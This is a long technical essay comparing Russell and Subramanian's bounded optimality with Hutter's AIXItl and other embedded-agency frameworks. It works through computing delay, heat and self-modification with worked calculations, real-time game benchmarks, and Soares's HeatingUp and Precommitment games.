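- π<sub>1</sub> is the initial program, and Π<sup>l</sup> is the set of all programs of at most *l* bits.
- π<sub>k</sub>, for later steps, is whatever the agent's part of the environment contains at step *k*.
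- π<sub>&lt;k</sub> is the record of these contents before step *k*, and π<sub>1:k</sub> is the record including step *k*.
- ρ(π<sub>k</sub> | π<sub>&lt;k</sub>) is the probability that the environment produces these contents, given the record.
- *u*(π<sub>1:k</sub>) is the utility of the record, and γ<sub>k</sub> is the weight of the step.
- *V*(π<sub>1:k</sub>) is the value of everything that follows.

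The formula no longer includes the time limit *t* because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. The agent may be able to improve the device it runs on. Orseau and Ring say AIXI and AIXItl can neither predict nor control this effect. The initial program still has a length limit, since the best program might otherwise be infinitely long. This limit represents the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. After the first step, the agent can grow as far as the environment allows.

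Orseau and Ring say that the equation "precisely represents the goal" of people trying to build artificial general intelligence. But it leaves ρ and *u* unspecified, and they admit they have little insight into ρ, which stands for the universe. They also concede that their framework might be a step backward from bounded optimality for AI with a narrow task. The formula hides the exchange between agent and environment, which makes the agent's actions harder to reason about.

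### A pattern that has to survive

Their main example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. The designer sets the cells inside a square of *l* cells, and this arrangement is the agent's initial program. The cells outside the square may start in any state.

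One pattern inside the square serves as the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 at every step while the heart exists and 0 otherwise, so the best initial arrangement is the one that preserves the heart for longest on average. Gliders from outside may destroy the heart. If the square is large enough, the best arrangement may have to learn about its surroundings and respond intelligently to them.

Suppose that only the first ten steps count, all equally, and that a glider will reach the heart at step 6. One arrangement takes eight steps to calculate the glider's exact path, so its heart survives for only five steps and its value is 0.5. Another moves the heart at once by a rule of thumb that works in 80% of the possible surroundings, so its value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The slower arrangement loses, like the exhaustive chess program, although the formula sets no time limit. Any real pattern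 that could calculate a path would need far more cells and steps.

The boundary of such an agent can quickly become unclear. The heart may drift out of the original square, and the cells that protect it may not be the ones the designer set. Orseau and Ring accept this and, for later steps, treat π<sub>k</sub> as a window onto the part of the environment that the utility function scores, which may be the whole grid. Their framework can formally express the questions of what an agent is, where it ends and what it means for one to die, but they do not answer them.

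### The best program and self-reference

When an embedded agent calculates the consequences of its actions, the calculation itself changes the environment, so a complete calculation would have to include its own effects. Orseau and Ring argue that their definition needs no special rules for this, because it assigns each program a value based on what happens when the environment runs it, then selects the program with the highest value. The best program may model itself in detail, roughly or not at all, depending on what works best in its environment.

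Bounded optimality uses the same approach to avoid the regress of thinking about thinking. Orseau and Ring's reply is enough for a definition, because every program has a value whether or not anyone can calculate it. But the reply doesn't help a designer decide how much a good program should model itself.

In Orseau and Ring's account, the only genuine choice is that of the agent's initial program, which the programmers or some other process determines. But the programmers are also part of the environment, so the agent ultimately results from the environment's initial conditions.

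### An objection and a smaller change to AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, grant that the space-time-embedded version seems to capture all the problems of embedded agents, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions. They do not develop the point, but the formula supports it, since every program is optimal if, for example, the utility function is constant. Orseau and Ring also prove nothing about how the best program behaves in any particular environment, whereas Russell and Subramanian could work out the best sequence of rules because they had specified the rules, the machine and the deadline.

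Wyeth and Hutter prefer to change AIXI as little as possible. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating the player. They study a variant called *joint AIXI*, which applies the universal prior to the whole record, including the agent's actions, and so expects its actions to follow the same kind of rules as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this approach would fail. One difficulty is that joint AIXI's rule for choosing actions is not among its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

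Wyeth and Hutter describe a simple environment in which the agent's action is 0 or 1 and the reward is the same number. For some sequences of actions, the confidence of joint AIXI's predictor never settles at 100%, though a person would notice the pattern after a few cycles. Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial remedy, which is to rescale the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1 across all possible next symbols. The predictor then learns any computable environment without randomness, whatever the actions. They think this result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance. They also do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure, since no computer program can generate them.

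Joint AIXI predicts a record that includes its own actions but not the computation that produces them. The next observation arrives one cycle later, however long that computation takes.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) develops joint prediction for worlds with several agents. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of the agent's actions and percepts. The agent revises its beliefs after each of its own actions as well as each percept.

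An agent can act differently if it regards its own choice as part of the world. Suppose it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If it treats its choice as evidence about the copy's choice, it expects the copy to choose the same way, so it expects a higher reward from cooperating. An agent that regards its choice as separate from the rest of the world ignores this evidence and defects.

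Unlike AIXI, these agents can appear in their own hypotheses. Some use a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Others use a new construction with a similar function. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the framework addresses AIXI's inability to consider itself part of the environment.

The framework's definitions of a universe and of the ideal agent contain no variable for running time. In each cycle, the agent solves its entire planning problem, then acts, then receives a percept. A universe assigns probabilities only to actions and percepts. Two agents that always make the same choices therefore produce the same universe in the same surroundings, even if one takes a second to choose and the other takes a century. Some versions look only a few steps ahead, and some consult their oracle a limited number of times, but neither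 limit gives the agent more time in the world. In the framework, extra reasoning can help an imperfect predictor but is redundant for an ideal one.

Wyeth and Hutter see a similar limitation in an earlier agent built with reflective oracles, though they otherwise consider the approach excellent. They say it is unclear how the agent would treat opportunities to improve itself, because its computation is unlimited.

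Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent that has no separate model of its environment and does not plan. For each possible action, it predicts the reward that will follow, given its own later behaviour. It usually chooses the action with the highest prediction and occasionally acts at random. Since these predictions are partly about the agent itself, its hypotheses must include a correct account of the rewards its own behaviour will bring. Kim and Lee can satisfy this condition with a reflective oracle. They relate the problem to embedded agency, but their description, too, goes directly from one percept to the next action and leaves out the time in between.

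### Bringing the computation back in

Other recent work does count the agent's computation. *From Grind to Grasp* treats reading observations, choosing computations, storing and using their results, and updating beliefs as the agent's work. It compares what agents can achieve within a given budget of work. An agent with unlimited computation gains nothing by saving a result, because it can always repeat the calculation. An agent with a budget may do better by building something now that makes later tasks easier.

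Every such comparison requires a fixed boundary around the system and a fixed rule for counting its computation. Bounded optimality is closer to this than Orseau and Ring's definition, in which the boundary may disappear and the environment determines how much the agent can compute.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) also treat the environment as the agent's computer, but assume more about it. Their environment can simulate any algorithm, and the same local rule applies everywhere, as in the Game of Life, where a cell's state two steps from now depends only on the block of 25 cells centred on it. An agent is a finite region that the rest of the environment can influence only through certain input cells. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such a region is equivalent to an ordinary agent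 in an environment it can only partly observe. They set no separate limit on the agent's computation, because a finite region has limited memory and cannot produce every behaviour.

They also give the agent a goal, which they call *interactivity*. To measure it, they take the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's future behaviour and subtract the length of the shortest program that does so when given its past behaviour. An agent that repeats one action forever scores low because its future is simple to describe even without its past. An agent that acts at random also scores low, because its past does not help to predict its future. A high score requires future behaviour that is complex to describe from scratch but follows from past behaviour.

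Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's highest possible interactivity depends on the size of its region. They also prove that an agent that stops learning is not optimal under a practical version of the measure, which is based on prediction errors. These theorems partly answer Wyeth and Hutter's objection by showing that a few added assumptions can produce definite results about embedded agents. But the results about learning apply only to agents that pursue interactivity, and a designer may want an agent to pursue a different goal.

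Lewandowski and colleagues also trained neural networks to pursue this goal. Linear networks with many layers sustained their interactivity, and larger ones reached higher levels, while the interactivity of nonlinear networks collapsed. The networks ran on ordinary computers and observed only their own actions, so the experiment compared ways of learning but did not test what happens when an environment computes the agent.

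## Does the world move while the agent computes?

The first difference between bounded optimality and AIXItl is what happens in the world while the agent computes. The environment keeps advancing in Russell and Subramanian's model, but waits for the agent in Hutter's.

### One clock for both theories

The two theories share no worked example, so the figures in this comparison are new calculations from their definitions. They use the three rules from earlier, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is again equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. A simple counterpart of AIXItl is a vote that runs all three rules, treats their qualities as claimed rewards and acts on the recommendation with the highest claim.

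The vote takes 2 + 5 + 7 = 14 seconds. If the environment waits while the agent computes, the vote always follows *r*<sub>3</sub> and scores 0.7, the highest score possible with these rules. If the environment doesn't wait, the vote always misses the deadline and scores 0, while the bounded optimal program scores 0.25.

A machine *k* times faster finishes the vote after 14/*k* seconds. For *k* above 1.4, the vote then has a chance of meeting the deadline, and its value is

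$$
0.7\left(1 - \frac{1.4}{k}\right)
$$

This reaches 0.25 when *k* is about 2.2. The best sequence of rules also improves on a faster machine, so the vote stays behind it at every speed in the table:

| Speed of machine (*k*) | Vote finishes after (seconds) | Value of vote | Value of best sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.210 | 0.455 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.455 | 0.578 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.602 | 0.651 |

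Both values approach 0.7 as the machine gets faster, because a world that hardly changes during the computation is almost a waiting environment.

The vote also does badly when there is no deadline but each second of delay carries a penalty. With a penalty of 0.05 per second, it scores 0.7 − 14 × 0.05 = 0, compared with 0.35 for *r*<sub>3</sub> alone.

If the vote keeps the best recommendation so far and acts on it as soon as the deadline's warning signal arrives, it becomes one of Russell and Subramanian's sequences. It scores 0.25, the bounded optimal value, if it runs the rules in rising order of quality, but 0.21 if it starts with *r*<sub>3</sub>. If it instead divides the machine's time equally among the unfinished rules, it scores only 0.08, because even *r*<sub>1</sub> then needs 6 seconds.

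Trying every candidate is therefore compatible with bounded optimality. The original vote scored 0 because it gave no answer until the last candidate had finished, in an environment where delay affected the score. Hutter's algorithm also waits for the last candidate to finish before answering. An interruptible version would lose the guarantee of Theorem 14, because a candidate that had not yet run might have made a higher claim.

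### Why Theorem 14 still holds

Theorem 14 remains true if time passes while the agent computes, because Hutter's expected reward, *V*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>, adds up the rewards of cycles *k* to *m* and has no term for the machine or the length of a cycle. Russell and Subramanian's value, *V*(*l*, M, *E*), does depend on the machine M, so the same program may be worth less on a slower machine.

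Hutter's intelligence order likewise compares claims made in the same cycle after the same history. The theorem gives AIXItl's computing time separately, and that time doesn't affect the ranking.

In a world that keeps moving, AIXItl and a faster program would have different histories. With a length limit of 20 bits and 1 millisecond per candidate, AIXItl takes about 17 minutes to complete a vote. Suppose a robot has to catch a falling cup. A candidate that controlled the robot alone could observe the cup and move the hand many times during the fall. AIXItl would observe the cup at the edge of a table in one cycle and broken pieces on the floor in the next. The theorem would still hold, because AIXItl's claim after that history would be at least as high as the candidate's claim after the same history.

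Hutter's cycles can represent one kind of overlap between agent and environment, in which both move simultaneously. The environment produces its next input without using the agent's latest action, so the action takes effect a cycle late. This lag is always one cycle, however long the agent computes.

### Delay as a fact and delay as a choice

AIXItl could learn that its world changes a lot between cycles. An environment that runs for 17 minutes before the agent can act again is as computable as one that runs for a second, so the universal prior includes both. Suppose AIXItl controls a car that keeps its last steering and speed settings until the next action. If it survived its first mistakes, it might learn to stop the car and leave it parked.

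However, AIXItl could not choose to compute less. It runs every candidate in every cycle, whatever action it took in the previous one. An action could make it answer sooner only by leading to a history on which some candidates happen to finish before their time limit. Even if one candidate has a crude but fast rule for braking, the car cannot brake until all the others have run.

Under bounded optimality, the time spent computing is a property of the program, so the designer chooses it by choosing the program. One program may brake by reflex when an obstacle is close and plan its route when the road is clear. It doesn't need information about how fast it computes, because a program that brakes too late has a lower value and the designer would not choose it.

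Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, analyse how much an agent can gain by learning when its computation is slow. In their model nobody can pause the environment, and a preset default behaviour takes over whenever the agent has no action ready. They measure *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible behaviour at every step, and divide it into three parts:

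- Learning regret comes from not yet knowing the environment.
- Inaction regret comes from steps at which the default behaviour replaces the agent's own action.
- Delay regret comes from actions that rest on outdated observations.

An agent that computes one action at a time misses steps while it computes, and learning cannot reduce the share it misses. Suppose the environment advances 60 times a second and the agent needs a tenth of a second to compute each action. The default behaviour then controls five out of every six steps. In the worst case, where the default is always a poor choice, the average loss per second never falls to zero.

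Riemer and colleagues treat computing time as part of the agent's design. To avoid inaction while the agent computes, they run several copies of the model with staggered starting times, so that one has an action ready at every step. Each action still depends on an old observation. The loss from old observations is zero if the environment is fully predictable, and it grows as the environment becomes more random.

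They tested the remedy on video games running at about 60 frames a second. In Tetris, models with a million or more parameters (adjustable numbers) did no better than random play when they computed one action at a time. With staggered copies, even a model with a billion parameters did much better. In Krull, a predictable game, agents outscored humans despite considerable delay. Delay made human-level play very hard to maintain in Boxing, where the opponent's moves are highly random.

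The same remedy would require a lot of computing power for AIXItl. If each vote took 17 minutes and the world required an action every second, about a thousand votes would have to run at once. Each would choose an action for a situation that was 17 minutes old.

### Experiments with the clock running

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, tested agents on the same games with the clock stopped and with it running. Their benchmark has 180 tasks from six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The agents read a text description of the game and choose among the legal actions. When the clock is running, each action stays in effect until the next one arrives. Scores measure progress towards a fixed target on a scale from 0 to 100.

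Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, a language model that took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a model that selects from a list of choices in about half a second. Each agent played ten test tasks in each of six types of game. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six types. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol's average score was 1.51 and Jev's was 13.51.

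The two agents' ranking reverses, as it does for the 14-second vote and the best sequence, though neither agent is AIXItl or provably bounded optimal. Speed alone did not ensure a good score. The fastest of the 13 models in the benchmark responded in a quarter of a second and averaged 7.42, while the highest-scoring model took 0.82 seconds and averaged 16.62.

Jev's results in one game, Bird, did not get worse when the clock ran. Pan and colleagues suggest that Bird may be less sensitive to delay because the agent schedules its actions in advance. They also used slow reasoning without delaying any move. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average with the clock running rose from 13.51 to 24.19.

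A slow agent may lose because its decisions are late or because they are bad. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, devised a way to measure the two effects separately. They trained a small model to imitate a scripted player in a shooting game that advances 35 times a second. They also had the scripted player send each situation to the model's server, wait for the reply, discard it and make its own decision. Its decisions were then as good as the original script's but as late as the model's.

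On one computer, waiting lowered the share of shots that hit by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points in three studies, and the model's worse decisions lowered it by another 6.3 to 8.6 points. On a second computer, where the game almost never advanced without a new decision, the loss from waiting disappeared, but worse decisions still lowered the share by 5.6 points. The loss from waiting therefore depended on the machine, which is why Russell and Subramanian's definition of value includes the machine, M.

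Shin and colleagues also simulated a conveyor belt with a deadline of 400 milliseconds for each decision. Once the delay exceeded the deadline, the quality of the decisions made no difference. The 14-second vote has the same problem, because its recommendation is excellent but always comes too late.

In an experiment by Schneider and colleagues, agents under time pressure failed in different ways. They played Frogger, in which the player has to cross a road without being hit by a car. At the fastest setting, the model trained on a version that waited for each move made no reasoning errors, but it lost every game because a car hit it before it moved. Another model, which had to act within a fixed time limit, won 24% of its games and lost the rest through bad moves. The model trained with gradually increasing time pressure won 69%.

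Interruptible computation also helped in the experiments that Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. They used three games that advanced after a set number of tokens, whether or not the agent had chosen an action. When they reduced this number from 32,000 to 4,000, the average score of an agent that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05. Another agent combined a slow planning model with a fast one that could read the planner's unfinished reasoning and act on it. Its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58.

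Cutting the reasoning short did not work. A reasoning model that had to stop at its token limit scored 0.01, while a model that did not reason at length scored 0.39. Wen and colleagues found that the interrupted model usually had not produced a meaningful action. The sequences of rules avoid this problem because their quick first rule supplies a recommendation early.

### Is AIXItl asymptotically bounded optimal?

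Hutter says that AIXItl can do every job as well as the best agent within its length and time limits, apart from a factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup> in computing time and a huge delay at the start. This resembles asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO), which lets a program run on a machine that is faster by a constant factor *k*. The question is whether AIXItl is ABO with *k* close to 2<sup>*l*</sup>.

The assumption most favorable to AIXItl is that each of Hutter's cycles lasts exactly one of Russell and Subramanian's time steps, and that *t* is the number of instructions M executes in a step. Every program that runs on M then stays within the limit *t*, because a candidate that has not finished computing can output the empty action and continue in the next cycle. A machine somewhat more than 2<sup>*l*</sup> times faster can run all the candidates and choose among them within one step, so AIXItl can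 produce an action in every step.

Such short cycles also keep AIXItl from falling behind programs that answer early. On a machine twice as fast, the vote among the three rules finishes as soon as *r*<sub>3</sub> does, but it needs a machine seven times faster to finish as soon as *r*<sub>1</sub>.

Suppose also that every candidate's claim equals its true expected utility in the designer's environments, and that each claim has a short enough proof of its validity. AIXItl would then start with the best candidate and switch only when another had higher expected utility from that point on. On average, it would do at least as well as any single program on M, and would be average-case ABO with *k* a little above 2<sup>*l*</sup>.

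Hutter's theorem does not provide these conditions. It guarantees AIXItl the highest claim, whereas ABO concerns the resulting utility. Suppose *r*<sub>3</sub> can justify a claim of only 0.4, although its true value is 0.7. The vote then follows *r*<sub>2</sub> and earns 0.5 even on an infinitely fast machine. With a fixed deadline at 8 seconds, *r*<sub>3</sub> alone earns 0.7 on the original machine, so no *k* is large enough. The same happens if *r*<sub>3</sub>'s claim is accurate but has no short enough proof of validity.

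The two theories also weight environments differently. Russell and Subramanian use the designer's own probabilities, and Hutter uses the universal prior. A program that plays chess well against the grandmasters its designer expects might have a low expected reward under the universal prior, which gives those opponents little weight. AIXItl might then choose another program, and a faster machine would not change that choice.

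ABO does not count the setup time if the designer completes the search for proofs before switching the agent on, just as it does not count the time spent finding the best sequence of rules. If the search takes place after the agent is switched on, *k* has to cover it as well. With proofs of 1,000 bits, the setup takes about 10<sup>307</sup> steps. A machine would have to be 10<sup>298</sup> times faster than M to finish it in the time M takes for a billion steps.

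Even without the setup, the factor grows exponentially with *l*. The definition still works for any one machine, because a finite machine has a longest program, which makes 2<sup>*l*</sup> a constant. But for the chess computer with eight megabytes of memory, *l* could be as large as 2<sup>26</sup> bits, and *k* would have more than 20 million digits. A computer with more memory would need a larger constant. Russell and Subramanian's universal program needs a factor of only 4 because the designer has already found the best program for each deadline in its list.

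Instead of using a faster machine, one could slow the world down by a factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup>, though Russell and Subramanian considered this less realistic. If *l* were only 20 bits, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour would have to slow to about 10 centimetres an hour. An environment that waits gives the agent even more time, because the environment stops completely for as long as each vote takes.

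### Tasks that wait

The best defence of AIXItl is that some tasks do not change while the agent works on them. This is true of mathematical problems, and Schneider and colleagues say the same of programming and most other work on a computer. In such tasks, 0.7 is the right score for the vote. A theory may also leave out time to make another problem manageable, as Hutter did when he treated learning from little data and computing quickly as separate problems.

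People usually care how long a task takes even if the task waits. The video game Pokémon Blue mostly lets players set their own pace, but Riemer and colleagues point out that a large community competes to finish it quickly. Bounded optimality can represent this preference with a penalty for time, as it does for the waiting taxi. If time makes no difference, the designer can set the penalty to zero, and the vote among the three rules is then as good as any other program. So waiting tasks are a special case of Russell and Subramanian's framework.

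The defence also suits AIXI better than AIXItl, whose purpose is to limit computing time. In a waiting environment, raising the limit *t* never weakens Theorem 14, because the theorem still covers every program it covered before and may cover more. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer a smaller *t* to a larger one. Someone has to choose *t* on other grounds, such as the cost of the computer or how long its user will wait.

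Suppose a fourth rule has a quality of 0.8 and takes 20 seconds. If the environment waits for the agent, the rule raises the vote's score from 0.7 to 0.8. With a deadline within 10 seconds, the rule is useless, but the vote still runs it and now takes 34 seconds. The machine then has to be about 4.9 times faster, rather than 2.2 times, for the vote to reach 0.25. The bounded optimal program leaves the rule out.

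Katayama argues that an agent in the real world should have limited processing time at each step, even if the theory treats time as discrete. This limit amounts to a fixed deadline for each cycle, the simplest time pressure that Russell and Subramanian study. AIXItl loses nothing if its vote always finishes before the deadline. But if delay reduces an action's utility, an agent can gain by answering early, and AIXItl cannot cut its vote short.

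## Does computing affect the world in ways other than delay?

A computer gets hot when it runs heavy computations, and other agents may be able to read its memory. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute devised two games in which such side effects determine the agent's score, no matter how quickly it answers.

### A game that punishes heat

In the HeatingUp game, a robot called Rob can cooperate or exploit, and another player, Omega, can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If Rob exploits while Omega cooperates, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, each gets 1 whatever Rob does. Rob can exploit only after a long computation, which heats up its hardware. Omega can sense the heat, and it defects if and only if Rob gets hot.

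Rob cannot get the payoff of 3, because the computation required for it also causes Omega to defect. The most he can get is 2, by cooperating without computing much.

AIXItl cannot do this. It runs every candidate program in every cycle, so the hardware is hot before it selects one, and Rob gets 1 whether the selected program's output is to cooperate or to exploit. One of the candidates may be a tiny program that always cooperates. Running alone, that program would earn 200 over a hundred rounds, whereas AIXItl would earn 100 even if it selected that program every time.

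Theorem 14 still holds, as it does when the world changes during a vote. The theorem compares claims made after the same history, and in AIXItl's history Omega has always defected. Experience doesn't help either. AIXItl could learn from a temperature sensor that its hardware is always hot, but none of its actions switches a candidate off.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses another version of the game, in which an agent may take one prize from a box, or crack the box open with a very demanding computation and take all ten. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot, so a cautious agent leaves with one prize and AIXItl leaves with none. Wyeth does not think the example is very good. An approximation of AIXI that controls which computations run on its hardware would learn their consequences. Wyeth considers the problem somewhat unfair to an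 approximation without this control, though such an agent could still learn to predict the heat.

AIXItl has no such control, so the game is a poor test of how well it learns. But AIXItl lacks this control because of its design, and another program could win by leaving the same hardware idle.

### Adding heat to bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian's model as it stands does not represent the heat from computing, because the transition function takes only the current state and the agent's action. Suppose one program waits for ten steps and another computes for ten steps, and then both cooperate. They have the same agent function, so they have the same value in every environment, and Omega cannot treat them differently. If the designer left out the thermometer and assumed that Omega always cooperates, the best program would compute and exploit, scoring 3 in the model and 1 in reality.

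The repair is small. The designer can let the machine output a pair, consisting of a move *a*(*t*) and an amount of heat *h*(*t*):

$$
A(t) = \langle a(t),\, h(t) \rangle
$$

The transition function already takes *A*(*t*), so the environment can now include a thermometer, and the definition of bounded optimality stays the same. Three kinds of program matter in this game:

| Program | Omega's response | Rob's utility |
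|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without computing | Cooperates | 2 |
| Computes, then cooperates | Defects | 1 |
| Computes, then exploits | Defects | 1 |

The program with the highest value is the one that does not compute. It needs no information about thermometers, because its value already reflects what Omega does. This result depends on the machine, since every program would have a value of 1 if M gave off the same heat whatever it ran.

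The same repair would not help AIXItl. A candidate could output "cooperate and stay cool", but AIXItl could not carry out the second part while running all the other candidates. Bounded optimality defines each program's value as if that program ran alone on the machine, and only the selected program ever runs there. AIXItl compares programs by running them on the machine that is playing the game, so the comparison produces the heat. If it could switch candidates off, it would be a different algorithm and would lose the guarantee of Theorem 14, as an interruptible vote would.

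### A player that reads the agent's memory

Soares's Precommitment game takes place on a two-cell grid and lasts five steps. Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. Rob's score is the value of everything that robots in the left cell hold at the end, provided Rob is there too.

Omega will drop its cargo on the third step if Rob has committed to dropping its own. Omega cannot simulate a program as large as AIXItl, so it checks whether the first eight registers (storage slots) of Rob's computer contain a short program, in a fixed form, that drops the cargo and then waits. To win, Rob moves right, rewrites its registers, drops its $1, picks up the $100 and returns home.

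AIXItl cannot rewrite its registers, because its choices go only to the output register and it runs the same program at every step. Omega never drops the $100, however long AIXItl trains, and Rob can do no better than keep its own $1.

Under bounded optimality, Rob's registers hold the program *l* and its internal state *I*(*t*), neither of which is an input to the transition function. The designer would have to add both:

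$$
X(t+1) = f_e(A(t),\, I(t),\, l,\, X(t))
$$

Programs with the same agent function can then produce different histories, so the designer has to calculate a program's value from the program itself. A short list of fixed commands is now worth $100. Soares wrote such a list and remarked that it is hardly a rational agent, since it learns nothing. Bounded optimality would still select it if this game were the only environment. A designer who wanted a program that learns would have to include games with different rules.

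AIXItl needs a larger change, connecting its output to the registers that hold its code. Soares points out that the result would no longer be AIXItl. The proofs about AIXItl assume that it keeps running the same algorithm, and a program that has rewritten itself might not have a model of its environment. Orseau and Ring's definition needs no change, because the agent's code is already part of the environment.

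### Objections to the games

One commenter blamed AIXItl's failure on the link between it and the robot. Every robot needs a component that turns a program's outputs into movements, and no program could win if this component could not move the robot to the right. Soares replied that Hutter designed AIXItl to be superior to every other program within its limits, and that a physical AIXItl lacks this property however it is linked to the robot. The same commenter pointed out that people can't rewrite their brains or stop them from giving off heat. Soares answered that an ideal artificial agent should win HeatingUp even if a person could not.

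Another commenter expected that an AIXItl able to rewrite itself would do very badly, because it would probably replace itself with something useless before it had learned enough about its environment to avoid doing so. The commenter thought the fixed program wins only because its author knew the rules.

A third commenter proposed limiting the damage with a wrapper program that keeps a backup of AIXItl. The wrapper runs each of AIXItl's outputs as a temporary program and restores AIXItl when that program finishes. The commenter argued that the agent would still be AIXItl, connected to the world in a more complicated way, and that it could rewrite the registers Omega reads. But it would have no control over the backup and would not understand that it could die.

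The wrapper might also help in HeatingUp. If Omega measured heat only when Rob moved, a temporary program could wait for the machine to cool and then cooperate. If Omega instead counted all the heat since the start of the round, Rob would already have lost the higher payoff because of the vote.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related problem in 2003 on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. He said there was a fair, physically possible challenge that could be won by reasoning unavailable to AIXItl. Shane Legg, another list member, guessed that the challenge involved Gödel statements, which are true but have no proof within a given system of mathematics. Yudkowsky said it did not. He expected AIXItl to be much better than people at recognising such statements, because it could learn from its rewards whatever rule the examiner used.

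Yudkowsky objected that AIXItl would betray even an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it would not recognise that the copy was bound to make the same choice. Computing matters here because both players run the same computation.

Bounded optimality has no built-in answer either. If the opponent is a copy of whatever program the designer installs, the environment depends on the program, as it does in the Precommitment game. Once the transition function takes the program *l* as an input, a program that always cooperates has a higher value than one that always betrays.

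A later critic objected that Yudkowsky judged agents by a few hand-picked games, when a feature that helps in one game may hurt in another. Someone else replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation. The objection is weaker against HeatingUp, because ordinary computers give off heat in every task.

### Charging for computation directly

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) distinguishes between limiting an agent's computation and reducing its utility according to how much it computes. Neyman limited the number of states a player's machine could have. In 1986, Ariel Rubinstein instead let each player choose a machine of any size and made the player's utility depend on the machine's number of states.

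Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, extend the second approach to programs of any kind. The agent chooses a program *p*, which receives an input *t* while the world is in state *s*. The program's output is *O*(*p*, *s*, *t*), and its *complexity* is *C*(*p*, *s*, *t*), a number that may stand for its running time, its memory use, its size or even how hard it is to think of. The program's expected utility is

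$$
\sum_{s,\,t} \Pr(s,t)\; u\big(s,\, t,\, O(p,s,t),\, C(p,s,t)\big)
$$

In Russell and Subramanian's model, computation affects utility only through the history it leads to. Here the utility function *u* takes the complexity as a separate input. Two programs that give the same answer at the same moment can therefore have different utilities, for instance because one uses more memory.

In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent has to determine whether a number below 2<sup>40</sup> is prime. A correct answer is worth 10 points and declining to answer is worth 1, but a program that takes more than 2<sup>20</sup> steps loses 10. A program that is always right but too slow scores 10 − 10 = 0, which is worse than declining at once. A program that answered correctly in time for 60% of the numbers and declined the rest would average 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4.

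The agent may not know how long a program will run or whether its answer is correct. Halpern and Pass therefore let the state *s* determine these facts too, and they allow states that are mathematically impossible. An agent that is unsure whether 91 is prime needs to consider a state in which it is, although 91 equals 7 × 13.

The charge can also stand for effort. Suppose an agent has to guess which of two equally likely possibilities is true. A correct guess scores 1, each signal is right 70% of the time, and reading a signal subtracts 0.1. The agent does best to read one signal and ignore the rest, for an expected score of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Halpern and Pass use this kind of reasoning to explain why people give too much weight to early evidence.

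Computing can change a game even if nobody has to wait, because it can directly reduce a player's payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, the usual equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, suppose that a player loses 1 point for using a program that makes a fixed choice and 2 points for using one that randomizes. Some fixed choice is then always better than a random one, because it does at least as well against the opponent and has a smaller deduction. But if both players make fixed choices, at least one can gain by switching, so the game has no equilibrium.

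This framework can represent HeatingUp by using heat as the measure of complexity. Rob's utility is 2 if it cooperates and stays cool, and 1 if it gets hot. The best program is again the one that does not compute, but the formula leaves out how the heat lowers Rob's utility. In the 2014 version for several players, each player's utility may depend on the complexity of everyone's program. But in the basic form of that version, the programs run in isolation, so Omega's program can't read a thermometer. The designer still has to build Omega's reaction into the utilities.

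The 2011 framework also covers only single decisions. It can penalize a driver for thinking, but it doesn't model the road changing while the driver thinks.

### Problems that unlimited computation would not solve

Heat and delay would disappear if computing took no time or energy. Wyeth argues that some problems of embedded agents, such as damage to the agent's code, have nothing to do with computational limits. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* points out that the world could affect a physical AIXItl in ways other than through its input.

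As Soares describes it, AIXItl might notice that the contents of its computer's memory match its own calculations, but not expect a change in the memory to alter the results. It would then not pay a penny to protect the memory from a cosmic ray. Some commenters replied that AIXI could learn to predict a machine that looks just like itself. It could, but its formula would still treat its own later actions as free choices, whatever happened to that machine.

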